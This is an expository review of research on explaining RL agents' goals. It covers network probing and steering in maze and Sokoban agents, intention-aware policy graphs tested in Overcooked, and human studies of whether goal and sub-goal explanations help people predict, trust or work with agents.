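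They also tried to change how strongly the network pursued each goal. They recorded its activity in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector in 100 mazes made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. So each vector could change how strongly the agent pursued a goal in only one direction.

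It is also unclear how far the edits change the network's goal rather than what it perceives. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese. An agent that still has cheese as its goal but can't see any would behave the same way. The edits do show that the network steers by where it registers cheese, which supports the explanation "it went there because it registered cheese there", but they don't show that a separate part of the network makes cheese a goal.

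### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues looked inside their Sokoban agent for a plan covering the whole board. They trained small probes to predict from which direction the agent would next step onto each square, if at all, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes used only the network's activity at that square. They did far better than probes trained on the visible board, which were included in case the answers were obvious from the position.

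They then made the agent wait five steps before its first move. This gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, and the decoded plan became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its plans well. In some examples, the decoded plan first sent a box along a route that looked short, then changed to a longer one that would work. This suggests that the network evaluates plans, but these are individual cases.

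For the interventions, the researchers designed levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random ones of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe's pattern | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe's pattern | Box's route: random |
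|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's patterns clearly worked better in every case, though the difference was modest for boxes in the first layer. The random edits to the agent's route gave very uneven results, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points. When there are only two routes, almost any disturbance to the short one may sometimes send the agent down the other. The 200 levels of each type were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs, so the sample has limited variety.

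The edited agent still pushed the boxes onto the targets. The researchers had changed how it reached its final goal, but not the goal. For the hospital robot, a similar result would be evidence for the explanation "it is going to the ward by the service passage", but would not explain why it is going to the ward.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar Sokoban network's plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 showed future movements directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel meant that a box on that square would go right. Some of these channels stored moves for much later. If two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, one channel held the second box's move until the first box had passed. A hospital robot with a memory like this could truthfully report its next sub-goal as well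 as its current one.

To test whether the network relied on its path channels, researchers erased what those channels had stored from the previous step. This cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action, in a test of 10,000 moves. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. Edits to the agent's own movement channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. These scores are lower partly because the movement channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. All these percentages measure control over a single move, so they aren't comparable with those of Bush and colleagues,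 who had to redirect a whole route.

The highest score, 99.7%, came from channels that pass the next action to the output. Someone who controls those channels controls the robot's next move but learns almost nothing about its goal. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence about a goal only if it changes behaviour over many steps in a way that fits the new goal. For example, an edit labelled "charger" that makes the robot turn right once may only have encoded "right". "Charger" is a much better description if the edit makes the robot find its way to the charger from several different rooms.

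Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove the last few steps, so another path can replace it. Using this knowledge, they made the path-extending connections 1.4 times as strong, and the agent solved a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 boards. They analysed one network in detail, with supporting results from four others, and couldn't interpret 21 of the main network's channels.

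Sokoban is unusually convenient for this kind of research. Its boards are grids, and the networks store information in grids of the same shape, so researchers know where to look for a plan about a given square. Bush and colleagues also found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

### When a sub-goal is readable but hard to change

A network's sub-goal may be easiest to detect in a part of the network where an engineer can't easily change it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks on recordings of expert agents to predict the agents' actions. The agents visited coloured places in a certain order, some by moving on a grid and others by controlling a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings weren't labelled with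 the place an agent was heading for.

In the grid world, a probe could still identify the current sub-goal from the network's activity. The probe became more accurate as the agent moved, so the network was evidently inferring the sub-goal from the path so far. The sub-goal became easier to identify up to the fourth of six layers and remained identifiable until the last.

The researchers then trained a separate *controller* for each sub-goal, which changed the activity in one layer to make the network head for that place. By turning the controllers on in the right order, they got the network to complete sequences that were longer than those in training and in new orders. The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although the sub-goal could still be read at the end of the network. The researchers suggest that the later layers turn a sub-goal into individual movements. An engineer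 who edited the layer where the probe did best might therefore choose one too late to redirect the agent.

These networks learned by imitating other agents, not from rewards, so the result may not apply to the hospital robot. The controllers also learned from examples labelled with the correct sub-goals. They show that the network can be steered towards a sub-goal from its middle layers, but not that it normally steers itself this way.

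Kobayashi and colleagues then trained another network to choose the controllers without labels. It learned to keep one controller active for many steps before changing to another, and a *switching unit* with a value between 0 and 1 governed the changes. An engineer could read this unit to see when the system moved to a new sub-goal, which is part of what Dazeley and colleagues had asked for. The engineer would still have to work out where each controller led and what made the unit switch.

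### Checking what the agent has registered

Probes can also reveal what an agent has perceived, even if they can't prove what it is trying to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used them to decode how a language model crossing a grid represented its own position and its goal's, and which moves it was planning. The researchers could then judge the model's actions against both the real grid and the model's own, possibly mistaken, picture of it.

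This could help explain why the hospital robot fetches a card when the locker is already open. Judging by behaviour alone, the robot likely either values cards for their own sake or doesn't detect that the locker is open. If a probe can reliably tell open lockers from closed ones by reading the network, the network has that information, and the second explanation becomes less likely. It isn't ruled out, because the part of the network that chooses the route may not use the information. The engineer can test this by changing the activity from "closed" to "open" in a situation where the robot normally responds to an open locker. If a well-tested edit has no effect there, the robot is probably failing to use what it perceives rather than pursuing an odd goal.

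There is less internal evidence about switches between goals. Mini and colleagues could edit where the maze network represented the cheese, but they predicted whether the agent would choose the cheese or the corner from distances measured in the maze. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal. "It went to the corner because the cheese was far away" is a reasonable explanation, but it rests on the agent's behavior in thousands of mazes.

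## Explanations drawn from observed behavioural dispositions

The explanation that the maze agent went to the corner because the cheese was far away describes what the agent tends to do. The hospital could use a log of its robot's trips to explain the robot's behaviour in the same way. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition, but psychologists and AI researchers also use the word for two other things.

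### Three senses of "disposition"

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), compared mental dispositions to the brittleness of glass. A pane is brittle if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Similarly, the robot has a disposition to fetch a key card if it would do so whenever it has no card and the locker is shut. Such a claim connects a condition with an action but does not specify the mechanism that produces the action.

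In Böhm and Pfister's model of everyday explanation, a disposition is a lasting trait, such as being careful or impatient. Temporary states such as fear are a separate category. A nurse who says a robot delivered late because it is "a cautious machine" is explaining the delay by a disposition.

By contrast, Dazeley and colleagues use "disposition" to mean the state that determines which goal an agent pursues. An example is the weight the agent gives to delivery, which might drop for an hour after a near miss.

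A log of behaviour is direct evidence of a tendency in Ryle's sense, provided the relevant condition has come up often enough. A trait such as caution takes longer to establish because it is a collection of tendencies in different places, and a robot that is slow in corridors may be reckless in lifts or waiting rooms. The goal-selecting state is the hardest to recover because we can infer it from a log only if it correlates with something recorded.

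### From a log to an intention

Policy graphs are summaries that link recorded situations to an agent's next actions. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) extended them to explain an action by the purpose it serves, which they call a *telic explanation*. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter conference version. The method needs no access to the agent's reward function or network, and it has five steps.

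1. A person chooses a set of *predicates*, which are named facts such as "at the fork" or "holding medicine". A program uses them to describe every moment in the log, and moments with the same description count as the same state s.
2. The program counts how often the agent was in each state, how often it took each action a there, and which state s′ came next. Dividing the counts gives the probabilities P(s), P(a | s) and P(s′ | a, s).
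3. A person proposes a *desire*, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfil the desire in those states. At this stage, it is only the observer's guess about what the agent is after.
4. The program calculates the *intention* I_d(s), the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from state s.
5. The observer sets a *commitment threshold* C between 0 and 1, and the program attributes the intention only in states where I_d(s) is at least C.

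The formula for the fourth step adds up every path by which the agent could get there:

I_d(s) = sum over paths from s to S_d of P(path) × P(a_d | last state)

A path ends the first time the agent fulfils the desire. Otherwise, the sum would be the expected number of fulfilments, which can exceed 1.

Suppose the log covers many trips on which the hospital robot starts at the fork with medicine on board. It turns right to the ward door 80% of the time and left into the pharmacy corridor 20%. At the ward door, it hands over the medicine 90% of the time; otherwise the trip ends without a delivery. From the pharmacy corridor, it returns to the fork half the time; otherwise the trip ends without a delivery. The proposed desire is to hand over the medicine at the ward door.

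The program works backwards from the ward door, where the intention is 0.9, so the fork receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The pharmacy corridor receives half of that, 0.36, because the robot may come back and try again. A fifth of the 0.36 then returns to the fork, adding 0.072, and each further loop adds a tenth of what the previous loop added. The program stops when the additions become negligible, giving totals of 0.8 at the fork and 0.4 in the pharmacy corridor.

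Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use two scores to judge the result. *Interpretability* is the share of recorded moments at which the program attributes an intention. *Reliability* is the average value of I_d over those moments, which estimates how often the agent goes on to fulfil an attributed intention. On these trips, half the recorded moments are at the fork, 40% are at the ward door and 10% are in the pharmacy corridor.

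| Threshold C | Where the robot "intends to deliver" | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Everywhere | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | Fork and ward door | 90% | 84% |
| 0.85 | Ward door only | 40% | 90% |

With a low threshold, more of the robot's behaviour can be explained, but the explanations are wrong more often. A nurse who wants a rough idea might accept 0.3, while someone about to wheel a bed across the robot's path would want a higher threshold.

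### What, why and how

The program uses the graph to answer three kinds of question. When asked "What do you intend to do?", it lists every desire whose intention is at least C in the current state. At the fork, with C set to 0.5, the answer is a delivery, with a probability of 0.8.

The program answers "Why did you do that?" by comparing the intention before and after the action. Turning right raises the intention to deliver from 0.8 to 0.9, so the program can explain the turn as a step towards a delivery. Turning left lowers it to 0.4. If the left turn doesn't further any other proposed desire, the program classifies it as unintentional. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make an exception for gambles. Buying a lottery ticket usually leaves the buyer poorer, but the chance of winning still explains the purchase. So the program also reports how likely an action is to raise the intention, and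 the average intention in those cases.

To answer "How will you do it?", the program repeatedly moves to the next state with the highest intention and lists the steps. The resulting optimistic plan is to turn right, then hand over the medicine. A second version picks each next step at random, in proportion to how often it occurred, and records which paths succeed and those where the intention falls below C.

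The choice of questions follows psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people explain most intentional actions by giving the agent's reasons. Each answer is also grounded in the log, because anyone can trace its probability back to the events that produced it.

### Results from a cooking game

The test environment was Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a video game about running a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to study how well agents work with people. Two players in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with what is in front of them. Agents that had trained with copies of themselves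 did very well together but much worse with a partner that imitated people.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained separate agents for each of five kitchens. Some learned together in pairs, while others learned to work with an agent that imitated human players. The baseline was a player that chose its actions at random. The researchers built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. The predicates covered what the agent was holding, the state of the pots and which move would bring it closer to each item. The researchers proposed three desires: putting the first onion in an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already had some, and serving soup.

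The best result came from a divided kitchen, where one player has to pass onions and dishes over a counter to the other. With C at 0.5, the agent on the side with the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and the estimated chance of fulfilling it was 91%. Its partner had no attributed intentions, because it couldn't reach a pot or the serving hatch. Explaining the partner's behaviour would require proposing another desire, such as putting an onion on the counter.

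In a cramped kitchen with a single pot, the agents that specialised in serving soup were attributed an intention only 15% of the time, although they were very likely to fulfil it. They appeared idle for most of the game. The random player also scored high for reliability, because in a few states even random moves soon complete a task, but it spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states. A high reliability score therefore means little without the interpretability score.

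The graphs can also show failures that the game's score does not. In a third kitchen, a pair scored 102 points on average, but one agent was never in a position to fulfil any of the proposed desires, and its partner did all the work.

In one example from the 2025 paper, an agent in the cramped kitchen is holding a dish in front of a finished pot of soup. Its intention to serve starts at 0.505, only just above the threshold. The "how" answer lists four actions: scoop up the soup, go right, go down and serve. The intention rises to 0.82 after the first action, 0.89 after the second and 1 after the third. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the low starting value to the agent's partner, which may be about to pick up a dish of its own, in which case the agent often leaves the serving to the partner.

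An explanation given at the first step would have been wrong nearly half the time, and one given a step later less than a fifth of the time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, in line with Cohen and Levesque's idea of commitment. From some point on, the agent's "intention quotient" for a goal has to stay high for as long as the agent believes the goal is unachieved but possible. An observer would therefore have to watch the quotient over time before calling the agent committed.

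### Does the graph match the agent?

The 91% figure is estimated from the graph itself. The program calculates it from the same counts it uses to attribute intentions, on the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state. If the predicates leave out something important, the estimate can be wrong with nothing to indicate the error.

*Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) checks policy graphs more independently, by using them to run *surrogate agents*. A surrogate looks up the current state in the graph and chooses its action from the recorded probabilities. If it does as well as the original agent, the predicates have probably captured what matters for the task.

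An earlier test used a simpler problem, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The original agent kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in 78.65% of runs, and the graph-based surrogate did so in 78.16%, but the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26. A graph can therefore reproduce an agent's success without reproducing its movements. This is a drawback for someone such as a porter, who has to share a corridor with the agent and anticipate how it will move.

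Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that surrogates did well in the divided kitchen only if they had a predicate for the partner's position. In the 2024 study by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the predicate's importance depended on the agent. Without it, the surrogate for the agent with the 77% and 91% scores lost only about 5% of the original's points. But the surrogate for an agent trained to work with the human imitator lost all 108 points, and adding the partner's position restored them. Yet that agent's interpretability and reliability scores hardly changed from one set of predicates to another, so these scores can't replace a test of the graph against the agent itself.

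### A robot that switches goals

A missing predicate matters most when an agent switches between goals. Suppose the hospital robot reached the fork on 1,000 logged trips. It then went to the ward on 500 of them and to the charger on the other 500, and it always arrived. If the predicates record only that the robot was at the fork, the graph has one state for all 1,000 trips, and each intention scores 0.5.

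With C at 0.7, the program attributes neither intention, although the robot was pursuing a definite goal every time. Lowering C to 0.5 makes it attribute both, and each is wrong on half the trips. The combined desire "reach the ward or the charger" would be perfectly reliable, with a score of 1, but it wouldn't help a porter decide which way to step.

The robot in this example goes to the charger whenever its battery is low. Adding the battery level as a predicate splits the state in two.

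| Recorded state | Trips | Intention: ward | Intention: charger | Attributed at C = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| At the fork, battery charged | 500 | 1 | 0 | Ward |
| At the fork, battery low | 500 | 0 | 1 | Charger |

As with the goal-directedness score, the value was low because of what the observer didn't know. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that when an agent seems to have an intention but doesn't fulfil it, the predicates may have merged two real situations with different intentions. Other possible causes they list are a conflicting intention, a desire that nobody has proposed and irrational behaviour. A person has to work out which cause applies.

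*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 short recordings of a car driving in cities, and the same problem arose with this real data. The maps showed where the traffic lights were but not their colour, so the researchers assumed every light was red. If half the lights were really green, a car that stopped at every red light and no others would seem to intend to stop only half the time.

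A running average of past results is harder to record than a battery level. The steering robot that balances speed against safety repeats a cycle of five trips: direct, detour, detour, direct, detour. In a graph that records only where each trip starts, the direct route scores 0.4 and the detour 0.6, so neither reaches 0.7. A porter could add the previous route as a predicate. The detour then scores 1 after a direct trip, but the direct route scores only 0.67 after a detour. He would need to know the last four routes to predict every trip. An engineer who could read the running average would need only that number, but she would be using the robot's internal state as well as its behaviour.

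Each added predicate also spreads the same log over more states. In the cramped kitchen, Domènech i Vila and colleagues' graph grew from 475 states to 1,734 when they added predicates for what the partner was holding and where it stood. Their full set of ten predicates allows more than 37 million combinations, most of which never occur. With enough predicates, every moment in the log has a unique description. If the log contained only completed trips, every intention would then score 0 or 1, but the graph would be no use for predicting new trips. The hospital should therefore leave some trips out when building the graph and check whether a new predicate also improves predictions for them.

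Predicates that make an agent more predictable overall may still fail to represent its desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a traffic light that goes up on green, goes left on yellow and picks any direction except up on red. Because green is rare, a graph that separates red from the other colours predicts the agent's actions better on average than one that separates green. But the agent earns its reward by going up on green, and only the graph that separates green can represent the desire to do that.

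### Desires that nobody proposed

The method can find only the desires that people propose. If nobody suggests that the hospital robot might be going to the charger, the graph will never show it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept this limitation but defend leaving the proposals to people, because a program that searched for desires by itself could mistake chance regularities for goals. Even when it found a real goal, the user would still have to work out why anyone would want that outcome. People already understand the desires they propose, so they need the data only to confirm or reject them.

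To find gaps, the program plots the intentions over a run and marks stretches where none reaches the threshold. In one game in the divided kitchen, the agent had no attributed intention from about step 200 to 280. Both pots were full of soup, and the agent was waiting for a dish that its partner didn't pass over the counter.

This procedure helps only when some of the behaviour looks unexplained. A robot that values key cards for their own sake may still deliver medicine after almost every visit to the cabinet. "Deliver medicine" would then score high throughout the trip, so observers would have no reason to consider whether the robot values the cards themselves.

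Some aims are also hard to express as desires. The papers examine actions an agent takes in certain states, and leave goals of maintaining a condition, such as keeping clear of people, to future work. Montese and colleagues partly get round this by proposing "unsafe desires", such as driving on at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead. A high score would flag dangerous driving but would not mean that the car wanted to endanger anyone, because a car that failed to detect pedestrians could get the same score.

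### Side effects with high scores

The problem with the unsafe desires is a general one, because I_d(s) measures only how probable an outcome is. Like the goal-directedness score, it can't distinguish taking a card from blocking the corridor if the robot nearly always does both at once. Driving up to the cabinet raises both intention values, so the program will answer a "why" question about that action with either one.

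Raising C doesn't help, because the robot is nearly certain to block the corridor. The stricter standard in *Towards Responsible AI* doesn't help either, because the probability of blocking the corridor also stays high until the robot has done it. Only changing the situation, as the causal tests of intention do, can distinguish the two.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent can be dangerous, and may be formally incorrect because some agents have no explicit intentions. In 2024, they argued that the practice is so useful and natural to people that its "burden can be ignored". In 2025, they were more careful and proposed judging an attribution by whether it is useful, reliable and interpretable. They don't discuss side effects by name.

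That defence is reasonable for a porter, who needs to know that the corridor will be blocked, whether or not the robot intends it. It is weaker for an engineer who wants to stop the blockages. If she believes the robot is trying to block the corridor, she may retrain it when moving the cabinet would have been enough.

The graph also can't distinguish means from ends. Published descriptions of the cooking agents' training disagree about whether the agents were rewarded for putting onions in pots. Domènech i Vila and colleagues report that each onion earned 3 points, but according to the 2025 paper, only serving soup earned a reward. The reported average scores match, so both descriptions appear to be of the same agents. An agent might have learned to value adding onions for its own sake if they earned points, or could have learned to add them only because that led to soup if they didn't. The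 graph gives the same intentions in both cases.

### Situations missing from the log

A graph contains only what the agent did during recording. In the game with the long wait for a dish, the agent later got stuck beside the serving hatch. It was holding soup, and it kept turning and trying to interact with an onion on the counter in front of it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never before held soup while an onion was there. This state wasn't in the graph, so the program could not report what the agent intended, although this was when an observer would most have wanted to know.

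Domènech i Vila and colleagues found that even in familiar kitchens, surrogates that chose their actions from the recorded probabilities spent up to 3.2% of their steps in states missing from the graph. Surrogates that always took the most common action usually met fewer such states, but in the divided kitchen one of them spent 30.6% of its steps there. No agent was tested in a kitchen it hadn't trained in, where the gaps would probably be larger.

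When a state is missing from the graph, Domènech i Vila and colleagues use a recorded state that differs in at most one predicate. If there is none, the surrogate acts at random. Using a similar state is sensible when the differing predicate is unimportant, but can give a wrong prediction when it matters. Suppose every locker in the hospital's log was shut, and today one is open. The nearest recorded state is the same except that the locker is shut, so the graph predicts that the robot will fetch a card, even though its need for the card depends on whether the locker is shut.

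Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues agree that observing the agent isn't enough to answer questions about actions it never took. They suggest someone with access to the environment could send an agent into the unexplored states and add the results to the graph. In the hospital, an engineer would have to open some lockers while the log was running.

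## Whether goal explanations and shared sub-tasks help people

An explanation of the hospital robot's goal can be true but useless to the porter. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and researchers have measured at least four different outcomes in such experiments.

| Outcome | What it means for the porter |
|---|---|
| Correct belief about the goal | He knows whether the robot wants a card or medicine |
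| Correct prediction | He knows which way it will turn at the fork |
| Joint performance | His bed and its medicine both arrive sooner |
| Trust | He is willing to let it work unwatched |

Knowing a robot's goal, predicting its actions, working efficiently with it and trusting it are separate outcomes, and one can improve without the others. A hospital porter may know that the robot is going to the ward but not which route it will take. He may predict a left turn without knowing whether the robot is trying to get a card. A robot that always gives way would save him time even if he didn't know what it was doing. More trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it.

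### A cooking partner with named sub-tasks

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) describes HA² (Hierarchical Ad Hoc Agent), an agent built around sub-tasks that people would recognise. HA² plays the Overcooked cooking game with partners it has never met. Its manager network picks one of twelve sub-tasks, such as putting an onion in a pot or serving soup, and its worker network chooses the movements to carry it out. The exception is the sub-task "unknown", which gives the worker no target.

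The researchers trained the worker first, giving it 1 point for completing the assigned sub-task, −1 for doing something else, and small bonuses for efficient choices. They then trained the manager on the game's usual reward for serving soup. The manager chooses a sub-task again at every time step, so a sub-task may last only a fifth of a second.

The researchers compared HA² with two agents that choose movements directly. One, BCP, had trained with a partner that imitated people, and the other, FCP, with a varied group of artificial partners. The researchers trained a separate version of HA² with each kind of partner, so that the agents in each comparison differed mainly in structure. All the agents trained for 48 hours on the same type of processor.

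The researchers recruited 50 people online for the BCP comparison and 25 for the FCP comparison. They excluded anyone who didn't finish, and any pair of rounds in which the person completed fewer than five sub-tasks in either round. Each participant played one 80-second round with each agent in each of five kitchens, in random order. After each round, they rated the agent on eight seven-point scales, and after each pair they said which agent they preferred. The researchers used t-tests to compare scores, ratings and preferences.

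| HA² compared with | People kept | Preferred HA² | Significantly higher ratings for HA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 47 | 57.7% | Understandable, intelligent, cooperative |
| FCP | 24 | 65.3% | The same three, plus fluency, trust and helping the person adapt |

With human partners, HA² scored at least 18.3% more than either baseline. Both overall differences were significant, as were the differences in three of the five kitchens. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list greater fluency and trust among their general findings, but those differences were significant only in the comparison with FCP. The preference percentages are based on pairs of rounds, not people. Each person contributed up to five pairs, which aren't independent, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values (0.007 and 0.0000018) suggest.

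The researchers had predicted that people would find HA² easier to understand and therefore easier to adapt to, and the ratings fit this prediction. The study measured joint performance and trust, but it didn't test whether participants could identify which sub-task HA² was doing or predict what it would do next.

HA² may simply have played better, since it also beat the baselines when its partner was a program, scoring 47.9% more than BCP and 18.0% more than FCP. Those averages cover three artificial partners, one of which acted at random and so could not have been responding to HA²'s aims. When the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and paired every agent with a copy of itself, the baselines' average scores fell to about 10, while the two versions of HA² still scored 112 and 127. The sub-tasks evidently made the agent more adaptable, but these results don't show whether they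 made it easier to understand.

People may have called an agent understandable because the cooking game went well. Similarly, participants in the tea-order experiment rated a robot's legible reach as more predictable than the straight reach they would have expected. But in the cooking game, the agents trained with an imitation of people got better ratings than those trained with a varied group, even though their scores were generally lower. Different people rated the two kinds of agent, so this comparison is only suggestive.

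A better test would pause the game at random moments and ask people what their partner was trying to do. It could compare HA² with an agent that scored equally well but had no named sub-tasks. If people identified HA²'s aims more often, its skill alone could not explain the difference.

### Sub-goals as advice

In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, Das, Kim and Chernova (2022) tested what happens when a program states the sub-goal outright. Participants ran a restaurant kitchen in a game and had to deliver several meals on time. An on-screen adviser called Manager Molly recommended each next action. The recommendations came from a planning program, not a trained agent.

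The 105 players were in seven groups of 15. One group got no advice. The others got one of three kinds, from an adviser that was either always right or right about 85% of the time:

- *The action alone*, such as "Chop the tomato."
- *The action and everything it could lead to*, which for the tomato meant a salad, a pasta meal or a veggie burger.
- *The action and its sub-goal*, such as "Chop the tomato for the salad meal."

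When the adviser was unreliable, players followed good recommendations about equally often with all three kinds of advice. Players who saw the sub-goal avoided more of the bad recommendations, though this difference was significant in only one of the two games. The explanation therefore didn't just make players more obedient, which would have led them to follow the bad advice too.

Das and colleagues created the bad advice by replacing the action a player needed with one for a different, later meal, which helps to explain this result. Anyone who checked the delivery times could spot this error from a message that named the meal. Such a message would be much less useful if the adviser chose the right meal but the wrong way of making it.

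Sub-goals also helped people perform the task. In both games, players who saw sub-goals from a reliable adviser delivered their meals with significantly less delay than players with no adviser. In a final game without the adviser, players who had previously seen sub-goals had the shortest delays, even if some of the earlier advice had been wrong. Their delays were significantly shorter than those of players who had received unreliable advice without explanations, so they had apparently learned something about the task.

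These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, and the messages were about what the player should do, not what a robot was doing. A player can judge whether the salad should come next, but a porter told that a robot is "fetching a card to open the locker" can't judge whether that is its real reason unless he knows how it behaves when the locker is already open.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

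*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured understanding and prediction separately. In a simplified war game, a trained agent chose which of four objects to attack. At each of 14 decisions, 124 participants with no background in AI predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. Another saw maps highlighting the objects that most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw bars showing how much reward of each type it expected, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

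At the end, all participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen the bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding difference for the maps was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

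The bars also revealed a mistake that wasn't visible in the agent's behaviour. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random. It had since stopped doing so unless it had no alternative, but it still expected heavy penalties for damaging its allies. Eight participants noticed that these expected penalties were exaggerated, and all eight had seen the bars.

Explanations had no consistent effect on predictions, and participants did not improve over time. On two decisions, every group did worse than random guessing because the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. On three others, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. On one of these three, people without explanations could get the right answer by choosing the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations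 tried to consider everything.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the combined explanations overwhelmed people. The group that saw them ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The combined explanations also added more time than the maps alone and the bars alone put together. This is reasonable evidence of a higher mental load, although the researchers inferred the load from timing and comments instead of measuring it separately.

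A good description doesn't guarantee good predictions. A porter may correctly say that the hospital robot balances speed against safety, but to predict its route, he also has to know how much weight it currently gives to each.

### Confident about the wrong goal

Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, asked people directly what an agent was trying to do. The four agents in the experiment played Ms Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. One earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its goal was to die quickly.

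Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions. They saw a picture of the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose one of the four goals, and rated their confidence. They saw four types of explanation:

- a video of the agent in similar past situations
- a summary, written by a language model, of the rewards the agent expected
- a map highlighting the parts of the picture that mattered for its action
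- a statement of its next action

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table below, "confident" answers are those people marked as confident or very confident.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Share of answers that were confident | Correct when confident | Average rating of own understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Reward summary | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
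| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Highlighted map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the agent almost as well from its next action as from the video, but they identified its goal far less often from the next action. They rated the reward summary lowest, although it led to the second-highest accuracy. A study that collected only ratings would therefore have ranked the explanations in the wrong order.

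People's confidence was a weak guide to their accuracy. Confident answers were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 35% for all 1,600 answers. The correlation between a person's average confidence and their accuracy was only 0.159. After people watched the video, their confident answers were more accurate than their unconfident ones, but people who were very confident after reading the agent's next action were right only 21% of the time.

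The reward summary helped mainly when a single feature distinguished one goal from the others. People identified the agent whose goal was to die about half the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals, they did little better than chance. To tell those three apart, they had to know that eating dots brings frequent rewards while eating pills and ghosts brings occasional ones. An accurate report of expected rewards therefore doesn't explain a goal to someone who doesn't know what produces those rewards.

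The most effective explanation was a video showing a selection of the agent's own behaviour, but it often failed when two goals led to similar actions. When the agent was after dots, participants chose pills and ghosts 46 times and the correct goal only 41 times. Towers developed both the video method and the reward summary, so an independent replication would be useful. Participants also knew that one of the four listed goals was correct, whereas a porter has no such list.

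### Why purposes sound convincing

People often prefer explanations that mention a purpose. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a car was doing in short animations. They told half of these people that the car was self-driving. Another 382 people rated the explanations.

The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher people rated its quality. These apparent references predicted the ratings better than references to other road users or the road layout did. It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself. When the researchers asked only what the car did, 38% of the answers still included a purpose.

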